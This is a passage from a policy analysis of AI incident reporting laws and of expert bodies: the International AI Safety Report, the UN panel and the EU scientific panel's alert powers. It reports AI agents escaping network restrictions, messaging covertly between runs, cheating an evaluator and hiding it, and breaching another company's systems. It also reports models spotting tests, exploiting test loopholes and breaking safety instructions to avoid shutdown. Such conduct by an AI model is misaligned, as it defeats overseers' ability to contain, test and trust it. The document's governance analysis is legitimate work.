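| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near harm | None | Each incident and its sources |
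| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news | Harm or plausible harm | None; daily runs on events 1–4 days old | Each incident or hazard |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The Act requires no publication of individual reports |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | Yearly anonymised summary, from January 2027 |
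| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Nothing yet; the duty starts on 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, providers send their incident reports to the AI Office, and those that sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to fixed deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the AI Office could not demand documents or impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, and its enforcement unit had 36 people.

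Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, confirmed at a hearing on 10 August that SB 53 did not require a report of the attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company, because the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The voluntary database, unlike California's mandatory system, accepts even a wrongly suspended account as an incident. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others, according to Booth.

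A shorter deadline would not have solved the problem either, because neither state's reporting period starts until the developer recognises an incident. OpenAI's staff had looked at the June alert and decided to carry on.

Confidential reports let a company describe a security flaw to the state without telling attackers about it. But a legislator who reads California's yearly summary may learn that developers reported four critical incidents and not whether any involved a model that escaped its developer's control. The state office could hold a clear refutation of the control premise and publish only a count of incidents.

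California could also miss some of the reports. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead, and under the text published by CounselStack, that rule does not have to require companies to report to California.

The breach has already led to calls for change. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the narrower scope a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it, Constantin reports. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Ziosi also argues that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

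## Expert syntheses: the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Incident records and benchmark scores each cover a single event or model. Someone has to judge what hundreds of them mean for a law, and few governments have the staff to do it. Two international groups of scientists offer to help. One writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in 2025. Neither group measures much itself, so the value of its work depends on how well it selects, checks and interprets other people's measurements.

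### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the Report to give policymakers a shared scientific account of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, chairs it. The latest full edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 30 people wrote it, and more than 100 experts contributed in all.

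Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a representative to advise the writers. The 29 include China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Researchers at American universities did help write the text.

The advisers cannot veto anything. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then comment on a combined draft. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the result.

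The International AI Safety Report also makes no specific policy recommendations. It may report that models now improve in new ways, but regulators have to work out whether 10^25 FLOP is still a sensible threshold. Leveson's method requires connecting each warning sign to a particular assumption and to a response, and the Report's readers have to make both connections themselves.

The International AI Safety Report marks uncertainty by describing the kind of evidence behind a claim. For example, it treats the evidence of harm from AI-generated media as robust, but warns that work on some future risks relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Where experts disagree, it sets out the competing positions. On the pace of progress to 2030, it presents four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to acceleration. These scenarios fairly reflect what people know, but they cannot be used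 to test the premise about pace, because almost any outcome would fit one of them. The report's statements about what has already changed are more useful.

### Updates between yearly editions

The first edition appeared in January 2025, and a shorter "Key Update" followed in October. Bengio writes in the update's foreword (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) that AI is moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, and that significant changes can occur within months or even weeks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give the same reason in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* and add that they want to keep the standards of the full Report.

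| Publication | Date | Time since first edition | Main change to the earlier account |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | January 2025 | – | – |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 9 months | New training techniques let models reason step by step and work alone for longer |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 10 months | More than twice as many companies had risk management frameworks |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | 12 months | Reliable safety testing before release had become harder |

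The October 2025 update revised the report's account of how AI improves. Bengio and colleagues explain that earlier progress had come largely from making models larger and using more data and computing power in initial training. Developers now also had systems that reasoned step by step, which Bengio and colleagues thought had consequences for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight. The update came nine months after the first edition and 13 months after the first reasoning models appeared. Some of that delay was unavoidable, since researchers had to study the new models before anyone could review the results.

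The number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but it was still uncertain how well the frameworks worked, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, which covered the November update. The increase shows that the kind of risk description California and New York require is becoming normal. It is not evidence for the control premise, because a company can publish a good plan for containing its models and then fail to follow it.

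PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) gives 3 February as the second edition's release date. No Key Update seems to have followed it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November report, still refers readers to the February edition. Governments have therefore probably gone ten months without an update, although the group that produces the report had considered nine months too long to wait.

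The decision to publish updates is modest evidence against the pace premise. Specialists who review AI research found a yearly schedule too slow, while California reviews its definitions yearly and the EU's broad evaluations are four years apart. However, important new findings can make a scientific review outdated without affecting a legal definition, which needs to change only when the findings affect which models the law should cover.

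The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was about two months old at publication. That evidence will be at least 13 months old on 1 January 2027, when California's first report on SB 53's definitions is due. Officials will need other sources for the Hugging Face breach and for any model released in 2026.

### Findings on testing, pace and compute

The second edition challenges the testing premise most directly by stating that reliable testing before release has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. They conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

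Experiments support part of this conclusion better than the rest. In a study by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, published before the Report's cut-off, awareness of being tested made OpenAI models less likely to take covert actions. A test can therefore make a model look better behaved than it is. The study does not show that models hide capabilities by performing worse than they can, for example by giving a wrong answer to a biology question they could answer correctly. Regulators therefore have more reason to worry about relying on tests of behaviour than on tests of skill.

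The evidence on loopholes became stronger after the cut-off, when METR could not reach a robust estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated.

Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in practice. They note that tests often seem to overstate how useful a model will be, because real tasks are messier. METR's finding that agents do worse when reviewers judge the whole result is consistent with this. An error in this direction exaggerates danger and would, by itself, leave the testing premise fairly safe. However, a model that recognises a test may also appear less dangerous than it is. These errors don't reliably cancel out, and nobody can tell from the score alone which is larger for a given model.

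In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The results were inconclusive, because the tests had not shown that the models had this capability either. The companies sensibly treated the uncertainty as a danger, but the protection came more from that decision than from the tests.

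The clearest figure on the pace premise concerns programming. According to the second edition, AI agents can reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" must mean a stricter standard than METR's 50% time horizon, which was already over two hours for GPT-5. A threefold increase in a year means doubling about every 7.6 months. If that continued for the four years between the EU's broad evaluations, task length would grow 81-fold, from half an hour to about 40 hours, a full working week. More recent figures for METR's tasks suggest faster growth, with task length doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, half an hour in December 2025 would have become about five hours by December 2026, although the trend may differ under a stricter standard of success.

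The second edition also contains evidence against the compute premise. Since January 2025, capability gains have increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, and from additional computing power when a model answers. California's threshold includes later fine-tuning, so it captures some of the gains from post-training techniques. No threshold based on training compute will include the computation a model uses to answer a question. Two models on the same side of the threshold could therefore differ considerably in what they can do. However, Bengio and colleagues report that more compute in initial training still improves models, so the evidence weakens the premise but does not refute it.

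### The UN panel and its preliminary report

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. It appointed 40 members to serve in a personal capacity, including two from the United States and two from China. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. A UN secretariat supports the panel, but the UN does not review or approve its findings, according to the panel. Its mandate excludes military AI.

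The panel must produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and it also publishes "thematic briefs" on urgent matters. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) dates the first report's release to 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The next yearly report will inform a second Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

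The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has a much wider scope than the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition narrowed its focus to risks from the most advanced models and left out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. The preliminary report covers these subjects along with health, farming, jobs and children's rights, so only a few of its pages are relevant to the premises of AI regulation.

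Those pages do add to the case against the testing premise. The panel points out that companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It also argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users. The AI Act's testing duty, however, applies to models. A model could pass every test in isolation and still become dangerous when a customer gives it a web browser, a password and a week to work unsupervised.

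The panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It bases this partly on laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. OpenAI's monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity four days before the report came out, and the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face two weeks after the report. The panel had described this kind of failure, but it had not identified a company or model or given a probability, so no regulator could have used the warning to prevent the breach.

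### Tracing the panel's evidence on pace

The panel states that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and supports this with several charts. Most of their data on capabilities comes from Epoch AI. One chart shows the best scores on three benchmarks. Another shows the Epoch Capabilities Index rising by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards.

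The second chart reproduces Epoch AI's analysis of the index up to December 2025, with slightly different numbers. The panel's caption omits the wide margin of error for the speed-up and the fact that the analysis was not tested against smooth curves. Epoch AI's more careful comparison of eight curves, published three months before the panel's report, also favoured acceleration, which supports the panel's conclusion. But a regulator who read only the panel's chart would be more confident about the size and date of the change than the data justify.

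A regulator who consults both Epoch AI and the panel could easily count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, one warning reduced confidence in a premise from 80% to 40%. If the regulator treated the panel's chart as a second, independent warning, confidence would fall to 10%. It should stay at 40%, because the panel would have drawn the same chart whether or not Epoch AI had made a mistake.

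The panel's figures also become outdated quickly. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. By November, the reported doubling time was about 3.6 months. The panel calls its report a snapshot that requires revision, and describes older results on AI research tasks as a floor for performance because models have since improved.

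### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The panel responded much faster to the breach of Hugging Face's systems. It published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility and less than four weeks after the technical reports came out. It released the brief unedited so that it would be ready for a meeting of world leaders in New York.

In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. The agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and the other company involved, with no human directing the individual steps. The panel relied on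 disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research.

Some of these findings are evidence against the testing premise as well as the control premise, which holds that developers can contain their models. A developer cannot treat separate runs as independent tests if agents can communicate between them, and a good result may be worthless if agents can cheat an evaluator and conceal it.

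The panel offers two explanations for the breach. The immediate one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody intended, leading them to deliberately break safety rules and hide it. Bengio says in the press release that researchers had long warned of what could happen when an agent has a misaligned goal, is capable enough to pursue it and works in an environment that does not prevent it. In his view, all three conditions occurred together outside the laboratory that summer.

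If poor security was the main cause of the breach, companies could make the control premise true again by isolating their test environments properly. If training was the main cause, better isolation would help for a while, but more capable agents might find ways around it. Both conditions were present, so the breach alone doesn't show which one was the main cause. Testing the same agents in a well-secured environment, or differently trained agents in the same weak one, would give better evidence. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen.

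The panel's definition of loss of control also differs from the one in the International AI Safety Report. In the report, Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining control, and they wrote in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. For the panel, it means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July breach does not contradict the February statement, since people did stop the agents, but it comes much closer to meeting the panel's definition. The control premise is more demanding than either definition, because it fails as soon as developers cannot contain and monitor their systems, even if they regain control a few days later.

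### Disputes over who is responsible

The brief's critics accept that something went seriously wrong but reject the panel's description of it. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They say the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts became the logical way to reach it. They would hold the company liable instead of treating its conduct as a technical problem of misaligned models.

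Tucker and colleagues' objection to the panel's language is persuasive in places. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. Yet they quote a passage in which the panel describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group. This interpretation relies on text the agents generated, which may not reveal what caused their actions. A regulator can safely rely on the records of which systems the agents entered, but should be more cautious about claims about the agents' motives.

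The critics' explanation also counts against the control premise, because a careless failure to contain a model is still a failure. If harmful shortcuts are the logical result of ordinary incentives, other companies with the same incentives should expect similar breaches. The dispute matters more for the choice of remedy. The panel discusses liability but sees difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues think existing grounds for corporate liability are sufficient and do not depend on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

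Others had raised related complaints about both groups before the brief appeared. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the panel's definition of AI for leaving out the people who design and train it, even though the panel elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) finds that the first International AI Safety Report focused on technical ways to reduce risk, and points out that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. The second edition partly addresses this with sections on institutional problems, such as companies' incentives to keep information private, and on how society can recover from failures.

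Anyone monitoring a regulatory premise who reviews only the model's behaviour would miss that OpenAI's staff decided to continue the evaluation after a warning.

### Consensus, overlapping membership and borrowed data

A group that has to agree on a text may leave out whatever some members dispute. This risk is greater for the UN panel than for the International AI Safety Report, whose writers can overrule their reviewers. The panel describes its preliminary report as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in every detail.

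However, the need for agreement can make a warning stronger evidence. Suppose it blocks two-thirds of the genuine warnings in the earlier example and nine-tenths of the false alarms. The group then issues a warning for 20% of false premises and 1% of true ones. A warning lowers a regulator's confidence in a premise from 80% to 17%, instead of to 40%, but the absence of a warning raises it only to 83%. If members blocked genuine warnings and false alarms equally often, a warning would be no stronger evidence than before. In either case, a regulator should not be much reassured when a consensus report leaves out a subject.

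It is hard to tell how much softening has happened. The panel's central warning, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, is strong. Its press release on the breach goes further, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The brief, as quoted by Tucker and colleagues, says only that neither alignment nor technical controls "are known to work perfectly". *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given two days after the brief was published, told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat". The brief's milder language could result from softening, or it could be a fair summary of a divided field. The brief is the better source for a regulator because 40 people from different countries had to be broadly willing to accept it.

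A separate concern is that Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel while publicly campaigning for action on the risks they assess. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf also sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers for the second edition of the Report. The Report's writing group included Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Scott Singer, the lead writer of the Carnegie Endowment report. The Carnegie report, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's preliminary report all use the phrase "evidence dilemma".

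Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never worked together, but it is still evidence. Most of the UN panel's members were neither writers nor senior advisers for the Report, and Bengio co-chairs the panel with Ressa. The two groups also define loss of control differently, which suggests that the panel did not simply copy the earlier text. Some overlap is hard to avoid when governments want advice from the leading researchers in a young field.

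The objection that a synthesis adds no new measurements is largely correct. If OpenAI does not disclose how much compute it used to train a model, neither group can supply the figure. There are exceptions, such as the Report's forecasts, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. A synthesis can also connect facts that look minor in isolation. The brief brings together the two companies' disclosures and METR's investigation, and the panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Legislatures also benefit from knowing which findings specialists from many countries accept, because a company that opposes an amendment will probably call the evidence controversial.

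A good synthesis, like the audit at Bhopal, has no effect if nobody acts on it. Neither the Report nor the UN panel can require a regulator to respond to a finding, and neither is supposed to recommend a response.

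## Expert alerts with legal effect: the EU scientific panel

Unlike those two groups, the EU's scientific panel can make a regulator respond to a warning. Its 60 independent experts advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. If a majority votes to issue a "qualified alert" about a model, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its legal powers. This comes close to Leveson's ideal of a warning sign paired with a response. However, a regulatory premise concerns every model that a rule covers, and each alert is about only one of them.

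### From suspicion to investigation

The European Commission's *Article 90* page gives two grounds for an alert. The panel may have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets those conditions. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which makes sense for a notice that can only start an investigation.

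An alert must include a point of contact at the provider, a description of the facts and the panel's reasons. Members can add other relevant information, including anything they have gathered themselves.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the voting rules. Members can start preparing an alert at any time without the AI Office's permission. Issuing it requires a simple majority of the panel's members, currently 31 of 60. Because the majority is based on all members rather than votes cast, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If only 45 members took part, the alert would need the support of 69% of them. The panel's rules of procedure could make this requirement easier to meet, since they may allow a silence procedure, in which members who do not object count as agreeing.

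The two-week period starts when the AI Office has received a complete alert. Before deciding, the AI Office can ask for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. Repeated requests could extend the two-week period to months. If the AI Office decides not to take measures, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to explain why.

If the AI Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, which brings together the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can then request documents and information from the provider, and must warn it of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can ask for access to the model and its source code, and can appoint outside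 experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation.

Article 93 gives the Commission its strongest powers. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can require risk mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so the suspicion behind an alert is not enough. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and end the case. Article 94 gives providers procedural rights, which EU Springlex (2024) traces to an earlier regulation on product checks.

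The European Commission's *Recital 163* page describes alerts as notices that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But the binding text, Article 90, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The AI Office must consider an alert but does not have to act on it.

### How the panel can get documents from a provider

A warning about a closed model may depend on facts that only its developer knows. The panel cannot demand these facts itself, but it can ask the Commission to request them if one third of its members (20 of 60) support doing so. The rapporteur, the member responsible for the task, must submit the request and show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.

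The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It can refuse, but must give the panel its reasons. It must also regularly report its decisions to the AI Board. Even after the provider hands over the documents, the AI Office can withhold them from the panel if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

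Panel members can begin an alert on their own initiative, but they may also need the AI Office's cooperation to get the evidence for it. Only a rapporteur appointed by the panel's secretariat can submit a request, and the AI Office runs that secretariat jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

Only the rapporteur and two other members, called contributors, can read the provider's documents. If an alert relied on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would not have seen the main evidence. They would be voting mostly on trust in their three colleagues, so a regulator should not treat the alert as the independent judgement of 31 experts.

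| | Information request | Qualified alert | Opinion or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One provider's information | One model | Can be general |
| Support needed | 20 of 60 members | 31 of 60 members | No figure in the regulation |
| AI Office's deadline | Two weeks once complete | Two weeks once complete | None |
| Reasons for refusing to act | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Publication | Reports to the AI Board | No explicit duty to publish | Public, unless confidential |

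### A hypothetical model below the threshold

Suppose a company releases a freely downloadable model with 60 billion active parameters and says it trained the model on 20 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (60 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 28% below the EU threshold. On public benchmarks, the model scores as well as several models above the threshold.

The panel would first have to decide which models to use for comparison. Recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, refers to capabilities "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold". Matching an old model just above 10^25 FLOP might be enough under that wording. But the European Commission's Q&A on general-purpose models links systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or to others with an equivalent impact. A model that only matched GPT-4 would fail this stricter test because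 the best models are now far more capable.

Evidence about the model's abilities would be fairly easy to get. Epoch AI's index would show roughly where it ranks, and the separate cybersecurity index would help to distinguish dangerous abilities from skill at mathematics. Since anyone can download the model, panel members could also run their own tests without the company's help. They would be wise to use unpublished questions, because developers of open-weight models such as Kimi K2 Thinking are suspected of optimising for public benchmarks.

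Panel members could also learn from outsiders at a hearing. If at least three members want one, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise it. The secretariat must publish the names of the participants and the conclusions of the hearing. For a closed model, the panel would depend more on the developer's documents, and therefore on the AI Office's consent.

Compute is harder to establish. Members could read the number of parameters from the downloaded model, but would have to rely on the company for the number of tokens. If the estimate is as uncertain as one that Epoch AI labels "Confident", there is a 31% chance that training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company may also have trained the model on text from another model. Adding the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that producing such text took in the earlier example would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

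This uncertainty hardly matters for the alert. If the model is above the threshold, the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, and the provider should have notified the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk. Only a designation below the threshold would be evidence against the compute premise, so a designation after an alert would not count as such until somebody had established how much compute the developer used.

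To designate the model, the Commission would apply the criteria in Annex XIII. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of compute, which the Commission can also infer from cost, training time or energy use (Springlex, *Annex XIII*, 2024). All three describe what went into the model, and by those measures the hypothetical model would look unremarkable. The Commission would have to rely on other criteria, such as tests of the model's capabilities or the number of people using it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, examines the use of a model's reach for this purpose. The Commission can update the criteria, but it gave systemic-risk criteria low priority this year, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex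 and cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

The wording of the AI Act could also complicate the investigation. Article 92 allows the AI Office to investigate systemic risks only in models that already count as models with systemic risk, and the hypothetical model may not be one. If the documents were insufficient, the AI Office could instead evaluate the model to check whether its provider had broken the law. Providers must notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, even one below the threshold, so the evaluation could examine whether this provider should have notified it.

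The European Commission's *Article 52* page has a similar gap. It mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk, but not after an alert that a model meets the conditions in Article 51. The gap probably makes little difference, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), designation would require the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. The model would also appear on the Commission's public list. The provider could ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only with new reasons.

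These duties would come late for a model that people had already downloaded. The Commission could stop the company from distributing more copies in the EU, but a recall would do little about the existing ones. An alert is much more useful for a model that the company still runs on its own servers.

### Why one alert cannot refute the compute premise

Recital 111 requires the threshold to be a strong predictor, but not a perfect one. Suppose "strong" means that it catches 90% of highly capable models, and that there are 30 of them. The threshold would then miss three on average, with a 96% chance of missing at least one. A single well-founded alert about a missed model is therefore close to what a regulator should expect if the premise is true.

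Ten missed models would be much stronger evidence against the claim that the threshold catches 90% of highly capable models. If that claim were true and the misses were independent, the chance of ten or more misses would be less than one in 2,000. But the panel cannot tell from alerts alone how many highly capable models the threshold caught. It would have to examine models on both sides of the threshold, which the alert procedure does not require.

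The panel's opinions and advice are better suited to this. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 68* page lists the panel's tasks, which include advising on the classification of models with systemic risk and helping to develop methods for evaluating them. The list begins with "in particular", so it is not exhaustive. Members can also take up such tasks on their own initiative. Nothing in the law seems to prevent the panel from stating in an opinion that the 10^25 FLOP threshold no longer identifies the most capable models.

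An opinion would have less procedural force than an alert, because the AI Office would not have to respond to it within two weeks, or at all. But the secretariat must publish the panel's opinions unless they would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. Legislators and courts could therefore read an opinion, and the Commission would find it awkward to ignore, since Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. The panel could strengthen its case by issuing alerts about several missed models and publishing an opinion that explains what those models have in common.

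Alerts can also provide evidence about the testing and control premises. For example, the panel might warn that a model can help people build a biological weapon, even though its provider had ruled this out in a safety assessment. If the panel was right, the case would be a counterexample to the testing premise. But as with compute, one failure would not show how often tests miss dangerous capabilities.

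### The panel's first six months

The Commission adopted the rules for the panel on 7 March 2025 and accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September. It did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, when it announced them in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026). By then the duties for providers of general-purpose models had applied for ten months, during which nobody could issue an alert.

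The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports a maximum fine of 3% of global turnover or €15 million. An alert in June or July could have started an assessment, but the Commission could not yet have compelled a provider to cooperate.

On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control. According to the European Commission's page on the panel, the members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and whether people can still monitor advanced models. The meeting took place 80 days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and almost three weeks after the UN panel published its brief on the breach.

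Panel members then helped write the questions in the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and in their safety and security practices. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

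The question about every breach could produce much better evidence on the control premise than press coverage does. Full answers would show whether the known escapes were exceptions or part of a longer series. They would give an escape rate only if the companies also disclosed how many tests they had run. The public may never see the answers, and the panel may not either. The implementing regulation gives panel members access to documents they asked the Commission to obtain, but it does not mention answers to requests the AI Office makes itself. The Commission describes the autumn requests as the AI Office's own, with questions from the panel.

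Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation has also raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to models that escape from a test environment. The answer depends largely on whether the company has placed the model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's FAQ, this can include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others. Only one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was public. If the Act does not cover unreleased models, an alert about one might not lead to any action, even if the evidence is strong.

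The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, its first in person. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the subjects it needed scientific advice on. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They could also propose their own subjects, so the panel could put the compute threshold on its agenda.

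No qualified alert appears in the public record as of early December 2026. Neither the Commission's account of the November meeting nor its page on the panel mentions one. An alert could still have been issued, and even closed, without the public knowing, because the regulation does not explicitly require anyone to publish alerts.

The panel was still deciding the scope of its work in late November and has probably not examined many models, so the apparent lack of alerts also does not suggest that every model below the threshold is safe. An alert about the Hugging Face breach would have added little, because the AI Office already knew about the incident and could act without one. The alert procedure is most valuable when panel members notice a danger that the AI Office has missed.

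### Independence from companies and from the AI Office

The rules on industry ties are fairly strict. Throughout their two-year terms, members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare interests that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the secretariat publishes these declarations. Most members work at universities, and others work for independent research groups, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector.

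The ban on contracts applies to each expert and does not mention the expert's employer. A member employed by an organisation that tests models for developers might therefore depend on a developer's goodwill without having a personal contract with it. Excluding everyone in this position would remove some of the people who know most about testing advanced models. Publishing the declarations is a reasonable compromise, provided members also stay out of decisions about companies their employers work with.

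The panel is not fully independent of the other expert groups, because Yoshua Bengio is one of its 60 members too. The same warning from all three bodies would therefore not amount to three independent findings. However, one member cannot decide a vote that requires 31, and the EU panel can use company documents that the other two groups may never see.

The panel's relationship with the AI Office is a greater concern. The AI Office helps to run the secretariat, which proposes the panel's rules of procedure and has to agree to them. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. It pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so the regulation provides no pay for preparing an alert on their own initiative, even though independence from the AI Office matters most for that work.

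The AI Act protects members' independence by forbidding them to seek or take instructions, and the AI Office cannot prevent a majority from issuing an alert. The regulation lets the Commission dismiss members for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, but not for an unwelcome opinion. The AI Office therefore has more influence over what the panel has the resources to investigate than over what it concludes.

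### Can the AI Office check what companies declare?

An alert is useful only if the AI Office has enough people to investigate it. Stan's July figure of 36 staff is roughly one person or fewer for each of the 33 to 55 models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 count, even if the staff did nothing else. Under Kumar and Manning's central forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028, the same staff would have four to five models each. Some of these models may not be on the EU market, but the comparison shows why the count premise matters. The workload would also grow if the panel found more models below the threshold.

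Uuk (2026) reported in October, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, that the Commission was also facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of its work on the AI Act.

The Commission is more confident. It says on its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office has established the structures and skills it needs to use its powers. The Commission treats technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when discussions are not enough. It adds that the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and that most of them have signed the voluntary code of practice.

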